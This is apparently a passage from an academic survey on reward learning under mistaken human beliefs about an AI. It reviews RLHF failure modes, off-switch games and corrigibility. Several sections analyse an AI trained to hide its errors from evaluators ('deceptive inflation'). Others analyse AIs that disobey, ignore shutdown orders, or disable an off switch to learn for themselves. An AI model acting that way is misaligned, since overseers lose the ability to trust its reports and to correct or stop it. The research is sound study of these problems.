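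Let the rewards for pressing the switches be r_L and r_R, with no reward for the end states. A reward is human-sufficient only if the supervisor expects the AI to press left, which requires r_L ≥ r_R. These rewards are the same in the true model, so pressing left is optimal there too, but it leads to the unsafe state. Every human-sufficient reward is therefore misspecified. A reward with r_R > r_L would make the AI safe, but the supervisor would think it was a mistake.

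The proof works only because the reward can't refer to the end states. If the supervisor could give a reward of 1 for reaching the safe state, that reward would be right in both models. A reward for pressing a switch is a reward for a means to an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an example where a reward that mixes in even a little of the person's beliefs about how to reach a goal leads to very poor results by the true reward.

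Rewarding states doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose an owner wants an AI to visit both the kitchen and the study, and it can stay in either room indefinitely. The owner thinks it will reach the kitchen first, but it will actually reach the study first. If each step in a room earns a fixed reward, the owner has to make the study worth more so that, in their model, the AI leaves the kitchen. The real AI then reaches the study and stays there. Rewarding only the first visit to each room would work in either order, but the AI would have to keep track of where it had been.

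Mechergui and Sreedharan say that their theorem rules out methods like inverse reward design, which look for one reward that fits both the intended and the actual environment. That claim is too strong, and they later say only that recovering the person's reward is not a general solution. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the original method, notes that the true reward need not come from the same set as the written one. In the switch example, the supervisor might be able to reward only presses while the AI also considers rewards for end states. Wanting the left switch pressed and wanting safety would then explain the supervisor's reward equally well. The AI would have the true reward among its candidates, but it would have to ask which one was right.

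### Finding a policy without a true reward

To turn this into an algorithm, Mechergui and Sreedharan consider only two kinds of expectation, states the AI must visit and states it must avoid. They also assume that the person expects the AI to choose an optimal policy but doesn't know which. Two conclusions follow from a human-sufficient reward:

- If any optimal policy in the person's model visits a state, the person can't have meant to forbid it.
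- If any optimal policy in the person's model misses a state, the person can't have meant to require it.

The possible forbidden states are therefore those that no optimal policy visits, and the possible required states are those that every optimal policy visits. These lists are more reliable than lists of the states with very low or very high rewards, because people often reward steps they think will help and give no reward for things they think will happen anyway.

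The algorithm finds the lists by linear programming, a fast and standard way to maximise a sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the frequencies x(s, a), which must satisfy

Σₐ x(s, a) = 1[s = s₀] + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

The first term is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, and the second sum counts arrivals from all states and actions. The total reward is Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a). To check a possible forbidden state, the AI fixes the total reward at its maximum in the person's model and looks for the policy that visits the state most. If that policy never visits it, the state stays on the list. To check a possible required state, the AI looks for an optimal policy that never visits it, and keeps the state on the list if it finds none.

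Another linear program then uses the AI's true dynamics to look for a policy that meets every possible expectation, with a penalty for each one it breaks. If the penalty is zero, the AI can act without asking anything. Otherwise, the AI asks the person about the states that caused the penalty, turns confirmed expectations into strict constraints, drops the others and solves the program again. As printed, the constraint for required states is only that the AI visit them at least zero times, which is always true, so a working version needs a small positive minimum.

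The researchers tested the method on five kinds of grid, in which the simulated person was wrong about things like obstacles, doors or a moving walkway. The table shows averages for the largest grid of each kind. The last column gives the results for a simplified form of inverse reward design.

| Task | Grid | Questions | Time in seconds | Expectations broken by simplified inverse reward design |
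|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The new method never broke an expectation, and it asked about far fewer states than the grids contained. Minimax-regret querying, which also asks questions, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative because it used a simplified version that could not ask questions, and a method that asks until it is sure will naturally break fewer expectations than one that has to guess. The simplified version also skipped the calculation of probabilities over rewards, and gave high rewards to every possible required state and negative rewards to every possible forbidden state.

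### Wants that seem too obvious to mention

In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) study what people leave out of their instructions because they assume it will happen anyway. For example, a tourist asks an AI how to get to an art museum. They don't know the city has a metro, so they expect to cross the river and walk through the centre, and they may be looking forward to it. The AI sends them by metro, so they miss the walk.

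In the tourist's model, crossing the river is a bottleneck, a state that every route to the goal passes through. The AI treats each bottleneck in the person's model as a possible unstated subgoal. If it can reach the goal by a route that passes through all of them, it takes that route without asking. Otherwise, it asks the person which ones matter.

This method handles one version of the tea request without needing the owner to suggest a plan. If the owner believes the cupboard holds only good leaves, every way of making tea in their model uses good leaves, so an AI that can reach those leaves will use them. But if the owner knows about both kinds and assumes the AI knows their taste, good leaves are not a bottleneck and the method does not identify them.

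The method also works when the person's exact model is unknown. It starts from a set of models the person might have and collects the bottlenecks from all of them. The set can be infinite, because a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, so is the number of combinations of possible moves to check.

Tulli and colleagues model the choice of questions as a separate MDP. Its state records which subgoals the person has confirmed or rejected, each question carries a penalty, and the AI assumes that yes and no are equally likely. They prove that the AI should first ask about any bottlenecks it can't reach at all. It can't commit to a plan until it knows whether any of them are subgoals, and a single yes to these questions shows that the task is impossible.

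On 4 × 4 grids with 20 candidate models, this strategy needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every bottleneck. On 8 × 8 grids, in three of the four environments, it needed 3.2 compared with 11.6. In the fourth, made up of four rooms joined by doors, both needed about 3.2. The researchers ran only three trials per setting, and several of the differences on 6 × 6 grids were not statistically significant. On the 8 × 8 grids, the AI spent more than five minutes narrowing down the possibilities. Tulli and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real users but plan to.

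### Does the AI know what the person thinks it can do?

Goal alignment and expectation alignment both assume that the AI already has the person's model of it. In the experiments, the algorithms received the exact model that the simulated person used, so the results don't show what happens when the AI has that model wrong.

A small error in the AI's model of the owner's beliefs could defeat the guarantees. Suppose the owner thinks the top shelf holds decaffeinated tea, while the AI wrongly believes the owner expects good ordinary leaves there. When the AI simulates the plan, its list of facts includes good leaves but nothing about caffeine. The AI only asks about facts on the list, so its questions will never reveal what the owner wanted. Expectation alignment can fail similarly. If the AI wrongly thinks the best route in the owner's model crosses a white carpet, it concludes that the owner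 can't mind this and never asks.

Hong and colleagues found in simulations that small errors about a person's beliefs usually led to small errors in the inferred reward. That is less reassuring here because one wrongly predicted route can make these methods rule out a state permanently.

Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning the person's model from behaviour, using methods such as those of Gong and Zhang or Reddy and colleagues. These methods learn what a person thinks will happen when they act themselves. This is useful if the owner describes how they would make the tea, because the AI can then simulate the plan in the owner's model of their own abilities. The methods are much less useful for learning what the owner thinks the AI can do, because someone who understands their own abilities can still be wrong about a robot's.

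A set of candidate models leaves more room for error than a single guess, but it must still include the true model. Enlarging the set makes that more likely, but also produces more possible subgoals to ask about. Tulli and colleagues suggest that language models could supply information about what users tend to know and want, which might help keep the set small.

Researchers have done little work on this problem. *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024) reviewed 46 papers from four AI conferences between 2020 and 2023. Most modelled what the person knows or wants, and the review found a clear lack of work on what the person believes about the AI. Only eight of the papers included user studies. Few treated the person as the AI's supervisor or teammate, although the reviewers expect they would have found more that did at robotics conferences, which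 they left out.

The AI could also correct the person's model instead of inferring it. It might say that it can't climb ladders but can reach the top shelf, and ask whether the owner wants the leaves from there. This is close to model reconciliation, a popular approach in human-aware planning in which an AI explains its decisions by pointing out where the person's model is wrong. The AI still needs a rough idea of the person's model to know which mistake to correct, but the person can answer in their own words and mention possibilities the AI hadn't considered.

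## What if the person's feedback rests on wrong beliefs about the AI?

People who rate an AI's behaviour can be as wrong about the AI as people who give it instructions. Someone comparing two clips of a self-driving car may expect it to drive better in future than it will, or may misunderstand what it did in the clips. Either mistake can lead them to reward behaviour they don't want.

Most research on this problem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has two stages. Developers first fit a reward function that makes people's choices between pairs of clips, or between pairs of a language model's answers, as likely as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train a policy that earns a lot of this reward. Some newer methods skip the reward function and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they rely on the same assumptions about the person.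 All of them give each clip a score S and apply the Boltzmann formula, which for two options becomes

P(the person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (S₁ − S₂)))

The formula doesn't specify what the score should be, and researchers disagree about what people consider when they compare clips.

### Three ways to score a clip

The usual score is the sum of the rewards within the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this goes wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the other, the car swerves away and only scrapes the wall. Only the scrape reduces the reward in either clip, so the car about to crash gets the higher score.

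Knox and colleagues propose scoring a clip by its regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best ones available:

S = −Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V\* and Q\* are values calculated assuming the AI acts optimally afterwards. A clip that contains only optimal actions scores 0, and any other clip scores less. Swerving was the best thing the car could do, so that clip now gets the higher score.

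But people may not expect the AI to act optimally. Dandekar and colleagues keep the form of the regret score but calculate the values for the policy the person thinks the AI will follow after training. They illustrate the difference with two clips, one of a car setting off along a cliff road and one of it taking the longer road inland.

Suppose each clip lasts a minute, and each minute subtracts 1 from the value of a trip. With a perfect driver, the whole trip is worth −3 by the cliff road and −7 by the inland road. Going over the cliff subtracts another 100. If the person thinks the car has a 10% chance of going over, they value the cliff road at −3 − 0.1 × 100 = −13. With β = 1, the three models make very different predictions.

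| Score | Cliff road's score minus inland road's | Chance that the person prefers the cliff road |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 0 | 50% |
| Regret against optimal driving | 4 | 98% |
| Value given a 10% risk of going over | −6 | 0.2% |

In the third model, the person's preference changes when they think the risk is 4%. Both clips show the car driving safely, so the person must get this estimate from somewhere else.

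### Which score fits people's choices

Knox and colleagues compared the first two scores with real choices. They taught people a game in which they drove a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who hadn't understood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

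Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did, with an average loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. A model would get roughly these losses if it always gave the person's actual choice a probability of 57%, 54% or 50%, respectively, so even regret left most of the variation in choices unexplained.

The choice of score mattered more when the researchers used the comparisons to learn a reward. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did, and with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without them, it learned policies worse than moving at random.

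Part of the trouble with summed reward is that adding a constant to every step doesn't change the choices it predicts between clips of the same length. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the van arrives, but the learned reward is +1 per step. Every clip of the same length gains the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same, but an AI trained on the learned reward would avoid ever arriving. Regret doesn't have this problem, because the change alters which actions are optimal.

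Confusing the two scores causes a different error. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers people who choose by regret while the AI assumes they choose by summed reward. In the cliff road example, such an AI would learn a penalty of 4 for setting off inland. The penalty reflects the time the cliff road would have saved, so it would be wrong on a day when the cliff road was closed.

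The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less true of people with little expertise. Their results support regret over summed reward, but the participants had driven the van and knew what it could do, so the study doesn't test what people do when they are wrong about the AI.

### What a wrong prediction can cost

Dandekar and colleagues also ask what people ought to believe about the AI when they compare clips. They define the ideal belief as one that leads people to make the choices that train the best policy. If the AI can learn and carry out any policy, and the person makes unlimited comparisons without error, the person should assume the AI will behave optimally. If the AI has limits, the person may do better to assume it will behave less well.

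Suppose the person's value for one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ. Let J be the expected total reward of a trained policy. Then

J(with the person's belief) ≥ J(with the ideal belief) − δ/(1 − γ)

This is because the error can change what the AI does only in that state. The AI loses at most δ on each visit, and the discounted number of visits is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 2 leads to a total loss of at most 20. If the person is wrong about several actions, the bound uses the largest error as δ. A more precise bound weights each error by how often the trained AI visits the state, so a mistake about a road it rarely takes does little harm.

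The proof makes several assumptions:

- Each clip shows a single action.
- The person always prefers the action they value more.
- The policy has a separate entry for each state, so feedback about one state doesn't affect behaviour in another.
- Training produces a policy that always takes the same action in a given state and respects every comparison.

A neural network violates the third assumption, because a comparison about one road can change how the network drives on other roads. The paper gives a looser bound for people who sometimes choose at random, but no bound for neural networks.

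The proof also works only if the ideal belief is accurate, which the paper's definition doesn't guarantee. Suppose the car would never go over the cliff. Someone who puts the risk at 3.9% still prefers the cliff road, so their feedback trains the car correctly and their belief counts as ideal. Someone who puts it at 4.1% prefers the inland road. They value the cliff road at −6.9 and −7.1 respectively, so δ is only 0.2 and the formula limits the loss to 2 when γ = 0.9. But the inland road is worse than the cliff road by 4. The bound holds here if δ is measured from the cliff road's true value of −3.

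A simulation in the same paper suggests that accurate beliefs and ideal beliefs can differ in practice. The AI had to cross a 7 × 7 grid to reach a goal worth 200 while avoiding two cliff squares worth −200 each. It took a random action a fixed share of the time, however well it was trained. The simulated person compared clips assuming that the AI would act as well as possible the rest of the time, but could be wrong about how often it acted randomly. The table gives the average reward after training.

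| Random actions the person assumes | AI with 0% random actions | AI with 10% | AI with 30% | AI with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four AIs, although the 95% intervals overlapped for one of those three, the AI with 30% random actions. Dandekar and colleagues explain that feedback from a person who expects perfect play teaches an AI this erratic to walk beside the cliffs, and it often falls off.

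For the AI with 10% random actions, however, the correct belief gave 1.47 and the belief that it never acted at random gave 3.11. Larger errors weren't always worse either. With an AI that never acted at random, a person who assumed 50% random actions did better than one who assumed 30%. The simulation shows that beliefs about an AI's abilities can matter a lot, but it gives less support to the idea that more accurate beliefs always improve training.

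### A crash video and a driving test

To find out whether such beliefs affect real people's choices, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to help improve a simulated self-driving car and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and safely overtaking a slower car. Another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. The third saw no video.

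Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove the same route for the same length of time. It drove legally in both clips but more cautiously in one. For example, it might stay behind a slow driver in one clip, and overtake and get further along the road in the other. Overtaking is the better choice if the car can be trusted to get back into its lane every time.

The analysis included 46 people from each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash was more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from the crash group (p = 0.229) or the safe group (p = 0.847).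 The study therefore shows that opposite videos can lead people to give different answers, but not that either video changed the answers people would have given without one.

The researchers excluded 113 people who failed their quality checks, then randomly dropped eight more to make the groups equal in size. They also kept only the answers in which people reported extremely high confidence. People rated their confidence after watching the videos, so the videos may have affected both their answers and which answers were kept.

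It's also hard to be sure that the crash video worked by changing beliefs about this particular car. It may have reminded people that driving is dangerous, much as the message in the trial on slippery ground affected feedback partly through something other than the measured belief. The researchers asked people which skills the car needed to learn, and a language model rated the comments as less positive about safety after the crash video. That suggests their view of the car had changed, but it doesn't show how much this affected their choices.

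The evidence that such beliefs make a trained AI worse comes from the theory and the simulation, because the researchers didn't train a car on the answers. They recommend showing people representative samples of the AI's current behaviour before asking for comparisons.

### Separating what people want from what they expect

Another approach is to leave the person's expectations alone and learn them along with the reward. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score a clip by the rewards in it plus the person's own estimate of what will follow:

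S = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

Here s_T is the clip's final state, and V is the reward the person expects from there on. The AI fits r and V jointly to the comparisons, and V doesn't have to be right.

They illustrate this with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. One clip shows it stepping left to the edge, and the other shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. A person may prefer the first clip because they wrongly think the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot out on the right, next to the treasure. Suppose an AI uses the regret score, knows the grid doesn't wrap around and assumes the person knows this too. It can explain the choice only by concluding that the person likes the left edge. With the new score, it can conclude that the person expects good things to follow from reaching the left edge.

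The AI can separate the two because some pairs of clips end in the same state. V is then the same for both clips, so a preference between them must come from the rewards along the way.

Someone who doubts the car's driving on the cliff road would give a low V to the point where the cliff clip ends. Even if those doubts were mistaken, the AI could still learn from their feedback how much they mind delays and crashes, and then choose a road using what it knows about its own driving. However, the score treats whatever happened during the clip as settled, so it can't represent someone who marks a clip down because a risky move worked but might not work again.

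Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward learned this way ranks whole futures as the person would. The proof assumes that the person judges every clip by imagining how it would continue, using one fixed picture of the world and of the AI's behaviour. It also assumes that, in this picture, the way a clip ends can affect what happens for a while but not the long-run pattern. A permanent crash breaks this second assumption, unless the person imagines a new trip starting afterwards. In the paper's simulations, the method recovered the reward efficiently even when the choices were based on false beliefs about the environment.

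### When the person sees only part of what happened

So far, the person has known what the AI did in the clip and has been wrong only about what would come next. Lang and colleagues consider people who see only part of the behaviour, such as the log a software assistant leaves behind. The person rates the behaviour by its expected value, given what they think probably happened. Standard RLHF treats the rating as if it were based on what actually happened, so with enough comparisons it trains the AI to do whatever looks best to the person.

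In their main example, an AI installs software and can hide any error messages. If the installation works, the log says so. If it fails with the errors hidden, the log is empty, just as it would be if the AI had never tried. Suppose the installation works half the time and the outcomes have these made-up values:

| Outcome | True value | Value to a person reading the log |
|---|---|---|
| The installation works | 6 | 6 |
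| It fails and the log shows the error | −5 | −5 |
| It fails and the AI hides the error | −6 | −3 |
| The AI doesn't try | 0 | −3 |

The person thinks an empty log is equally likely to come from a hidden failure or from no attempt, so they value it at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3. Showing errors has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5, which the person estimates correctly. Hiding errors has a true expected value of 0, but the person estimates it at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.5, so RLHF trains the AI to hide its errors.

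Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It means that the AI's behaviour makes the person overestimate its results by more than the best policy would, and so looks better than the best policy. The term doesn't imply that the AI intends to deceive anyone.

The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when an AI gives up real value to keep the person from underestimating it. Suppose a successful installation normally prints no message, and the person suspects that silence means the AI did nothing. RLHF can then train the AI to produce a long log that the person would rather not read. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

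If what the person sees is fully determined by what happened, at least one of these problems must occur whenever RLHF favors a policy that isn't the best. How good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The policy RLHF favors looks better than the best policy does but is worse, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

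If the person knew that this AI always tries to install the software and always hides its errors, they would read an empty log as a failure and value it at −6. Hiding errors would then look as good as it actually is. Lang and colleagues note that, in general, the gap between apparent and actual value disappears for a perfect reasoner who knows the AI's policy and how the environment works.

Something similar has happened with language models. Lang and Forré cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which people had too little time or skill to check the models' answers and programs, and the models misled them into overestimating the models' performance.

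### Does it help to model what the person saw?

An AI that knows what the person believes after seeing each log can interpret their feedback correctly. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed to find the best policy. Taking the person's limited view into account led to the best policy in three of them.

The remaining failure was caused by missing information. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI was set to hide errors, so the feedback reveals only an average of the values the person places on the two outcomes. A reward that strongly favours success with errors hidden fits the feedback just as well as the true one. The AI may therefore learn to hide errors even with a perfect model of the person's beliefs. The same information was missing in one of the three successes, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

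In the other two cases, the feedback was enough to determine the person's values. The paper proves that whenever this is true, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This guarantee weakens as the feedback gets closer to being ambiguous.

### Features the person thinks they saw

Lang and Forré do a similar calculation with their list of features in place of probabilities over sequences of events. Each feature ω has a strength λ_ω(ξ) in what the AI really did, ξ, and a strength ε_ω(o) that the person thinks it had after seeing o. If R_ω is how much the person values the feature, then

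True value of the behaviour = Σ_ω λ_ω(ξ) · R_ω

Person's score = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) · R_ω

Suppose someone in the robot-hand experiment gives a score of 5 to a clip in which the hand seems to grasp the ball but is only in front of it. Standard RLHF attributes the score to the clip's true features, so the AI learns that having the hand in front of the ball is worth 5. An AI with an accurate model of what the person thought they saw attributes the score to a grasp instead, and can learn to grasp the ball.

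The AI can even correct a score that the person got wrong. In an example adapted from the paper, someone gives a program 4 for being valid but misses its security flaw. They give −6 to another program that is just as valid but has a flaw they notice. If the AI knows what they noticed each time, it can work out that a flaw is worth −10 to them, so the first program should have scored 4 − 10 = −6.

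If the person had never noticed a flaw, their scores would say nothing about flaws, and a reward that favoured them would fit equally well. Lang and Forré define this remaining ambiguity precisely. Take any change R′ to the feature values that leaves every score the same:

Σ_ω ε_ω(o) · R′_ω = 0 for everything the person saw

The ambiguity is the set of all the ways such changes could alter the true value of what the AI does. If this set contains only zero, the scores determine the person's values for every possible behaviour. This holds if the true features of any behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features the person thought they saw in different examples. The person can misjudge many examples, but they need to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time.

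### Using a broader model of the person

The AI would still have to know which features a person cares about and what they believe each time they give feedback, and nobody has this information for a real person. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can sometimes be used instead. A model covers the true one if, for any values the person might have, it can reproduce both their scores and the true worth of every behaviour. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, any reward in it that fits the scores gives the true worth of every behaviour.

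The paper demonstrates this with a simplified robot hand on a two-by-two grid. The hand can move and press down, and the person wants it to press a button. The person watches from below, so they can't tell which row the hand or the button is in. They care only about the hand's position relative to the button, so rotating or reflecting the scene makes no difference to them.

The AI doesn't need to know that the person thinks in these terms. It can use an ordinary list of positions and actions, as long as it considers only rewards for pressing that stay the same when the scene is rotated or reflected. This model covers the person's own model and leaves no ambiguity.

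If the AI drops the requirement about rotations and reflections, its model still covers the person's but is no longer enough. A reward could favour pressing in one arrangement and penalise it equally in the mirror image. The two arrangements look identical from below, so the effects cancel out in every score. A covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the true one, so a broader model has a drawback here too, as a larger set of candidate models did with instructions.

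For complex tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a large AI model as the features. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple linear patterns in these activations, as covering requires. Developers would show the model only what the person saw and learn a weight for each activation to predict the person's scores. They would then show the model the full record of what the AI did and apply the same weights to the new activations.

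If the person's only problem is missing information, the main change to standard RLHF is that, during fitting, developers show the reward model only what the person saw. But most RLHF systems learn from comparisons instead of scores, and the guarantee doesn't fully hold for them when the features are a model's activations.

A person who sees everything but doesn't understand it is much harder to handle, because the model would have to overlook the same security flaws they do. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt may change a model's answers without changing its activations, and researchers have sometimes read the truth from a model's activations even when its answer was false.

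The paper contains no experiments. It suggests starting with simulated people whose features and beliefs are known, because researchers could then calculate the ambiguity in advance and check whether the method fails where the theory predicts. With real people, researchers would also have to find out what the participants believed they had seen, and asking might make them look at the clip again and change their minds.

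## Does uncertainty about values make an AI defer to the person?

An AI that has misread a person's instructions or feedback does less harm if they can stop it in time. But an AI with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent them from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether an AI would leave its off switch enabled if it were trying to serve the person but unsure what they wanted.

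### The off-switch game

The AI is considering an action and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person
- switch itself off
- tell the person what it plans to do and wait, so that they can either allow it or switch the AI off.

The action is worth U to the person. They know U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. Switching off is worth 0, and both players get the same payoff, as in any assistance game.

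Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth +3 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2. A perfectly rational person would allow the action only if it was good, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's choice gives the AI information about U before anything happens, with no loss from waiting, and such information can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average. This holds only if the person's choice depends on U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.1, and the AI would do better to act.

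Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 3 − 0.4 × e × 4 = 1.8 − 3.4e

This is more than 0.2 as long as e is below about 0.47, so the AI should defer even to someone who does only slightly better than a coin toss. A more confident AI should defer only to someone who makes mistakes much less often.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to someone who never errs | Deferring pays if e is below |
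|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 2.65 | 2.85 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 2.93 | 2.97 | 0.01 |

An AI that is certain of a person's values has no reason to defer to them if they ever make mistakes. Sometimes we wouldn't want it to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

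The kind of mistake the person makes also matters, and overcaution is the kind that leads a confident AI to bypass them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula that allows different error rates for good and bad actions. If the AI is 95% confident that an action is good, someone who stops every bad action prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. If they also stop more than 7% of good actions, the AI loses more than it gains by asking, so it acts without asking. Someone who never stops a good action is still worth asking, even if they let half the bad ones through.

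For an AI whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(the person overrules the AI)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, and its slope π′ measures how strongly their choice responds to the action's value, U. The first term is the benefit of the information, which grows with the AI's uncertainty. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if the person overruled it for reasons unrelated to U.

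In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened the AI's incentive to wait, but the AI earned the most when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Making an AI as uncertain as possible may therefore not be the best design. The loss from too much uncertainty was larger when the AI had more actions to choose from, because it also had to decide which one to propose.

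### Obedience declines as the AI learns

The off-switch game has one round, so it doesn't show what happens as the AI gets to know the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction in which a person orders an action at each step and the AI decides whether to obey. The AI learns θ from the orders. The paper proves that the best possible AI obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it eventually obeys only the orders that are best.

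Disobedience benefits the person as long as the AI's model of them is right, and in the long run the most erratic people gain the most. But in simulations where the model left out some features the person cared about, the AI disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always followed orders. Hadfield-Menell adds that such an AI keeps making mistakes however many orders it sees. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the AI more obedient, and it still ended up doing better than one that always obeyed. An AI deciding whether to obey therefore seems safer with a model of the person that is too broad than with one that is too narrow.

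Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features, for an AI that acts on the θ that makes the person's past orders most likely. Such an AI should follow almost any first order, because nearly every order is the best one for some θ. The AI obeys the first ten orders regardless, then checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would have refused several, its model probably lacks something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

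An AI that acts on the most likely θ takes the same actions even if it has the wrong β, because a wrong β only rescales the estimate. An AI that averages over all the candidate values of θ doesn't have this protection, although averaging is the best method if the AI's model is right.

### When the AI is wrong about what it could learn

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can remove an AI's incentive to defer. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer gets a sign wrong, so the AI calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

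The faulty AI is uncertain about θ, but it still doesn't defer to the person, because the risky action looks better to it whatever θ is. If the person tells it to shut down, it treats the order as one of their rare mistakes. In 5% of cases the AI is faulty and θ = 1, and the person then loses 50. That reduces the average payoff by 2.5, while the most the person can gain in any case is 2.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's literal AI was also impossible to correct in some cases, because of how it interpreted the person's actions. Carey's AI would have the same problem however it interpreted them, because the order makes sense under none of the rewards it considers.

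Carey then considers several repairs:

- The designers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it starts on the risky one, for an average payoff of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the situations where the button works, the faulty version does so.
- The AI gets a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts down even when nothing is wrong, so it is useless.
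- Shutting down earns the AI whatever it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the button has a small cost, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else.

Milli and colleagues' test wouldn't catch every error either. Suppose the AI can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It would predict the person's orders perfectly and so pass the test, but it would never shut down if shutting down were the good action.

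The theorems about deference don't cover these cases, because they assume that the AI draws correct conclusions about θ. Carey objects that people need an off switch precisely when something else has gone wrong. He would prefer a small, separate shutdown module with code that engineers could verify, in an AI that has no incentive to remove the module. He thinks this is feasible within an assistance game but doesn't show how to build it.

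### What if the AI can learn some other way?

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn about U only by letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then choose for itself.

In the example with a 0.6 probability that the action is good, deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 1.8 − 0.34 = 1.46. If the AI could instead disable the switch and find out U for certain, at a loss of 0.2, it would act only if the action was good, which is worth 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. More generally, investigating is better than deferring whenever the loss from investigating is less than 3.4e, where e is the person's error rate.

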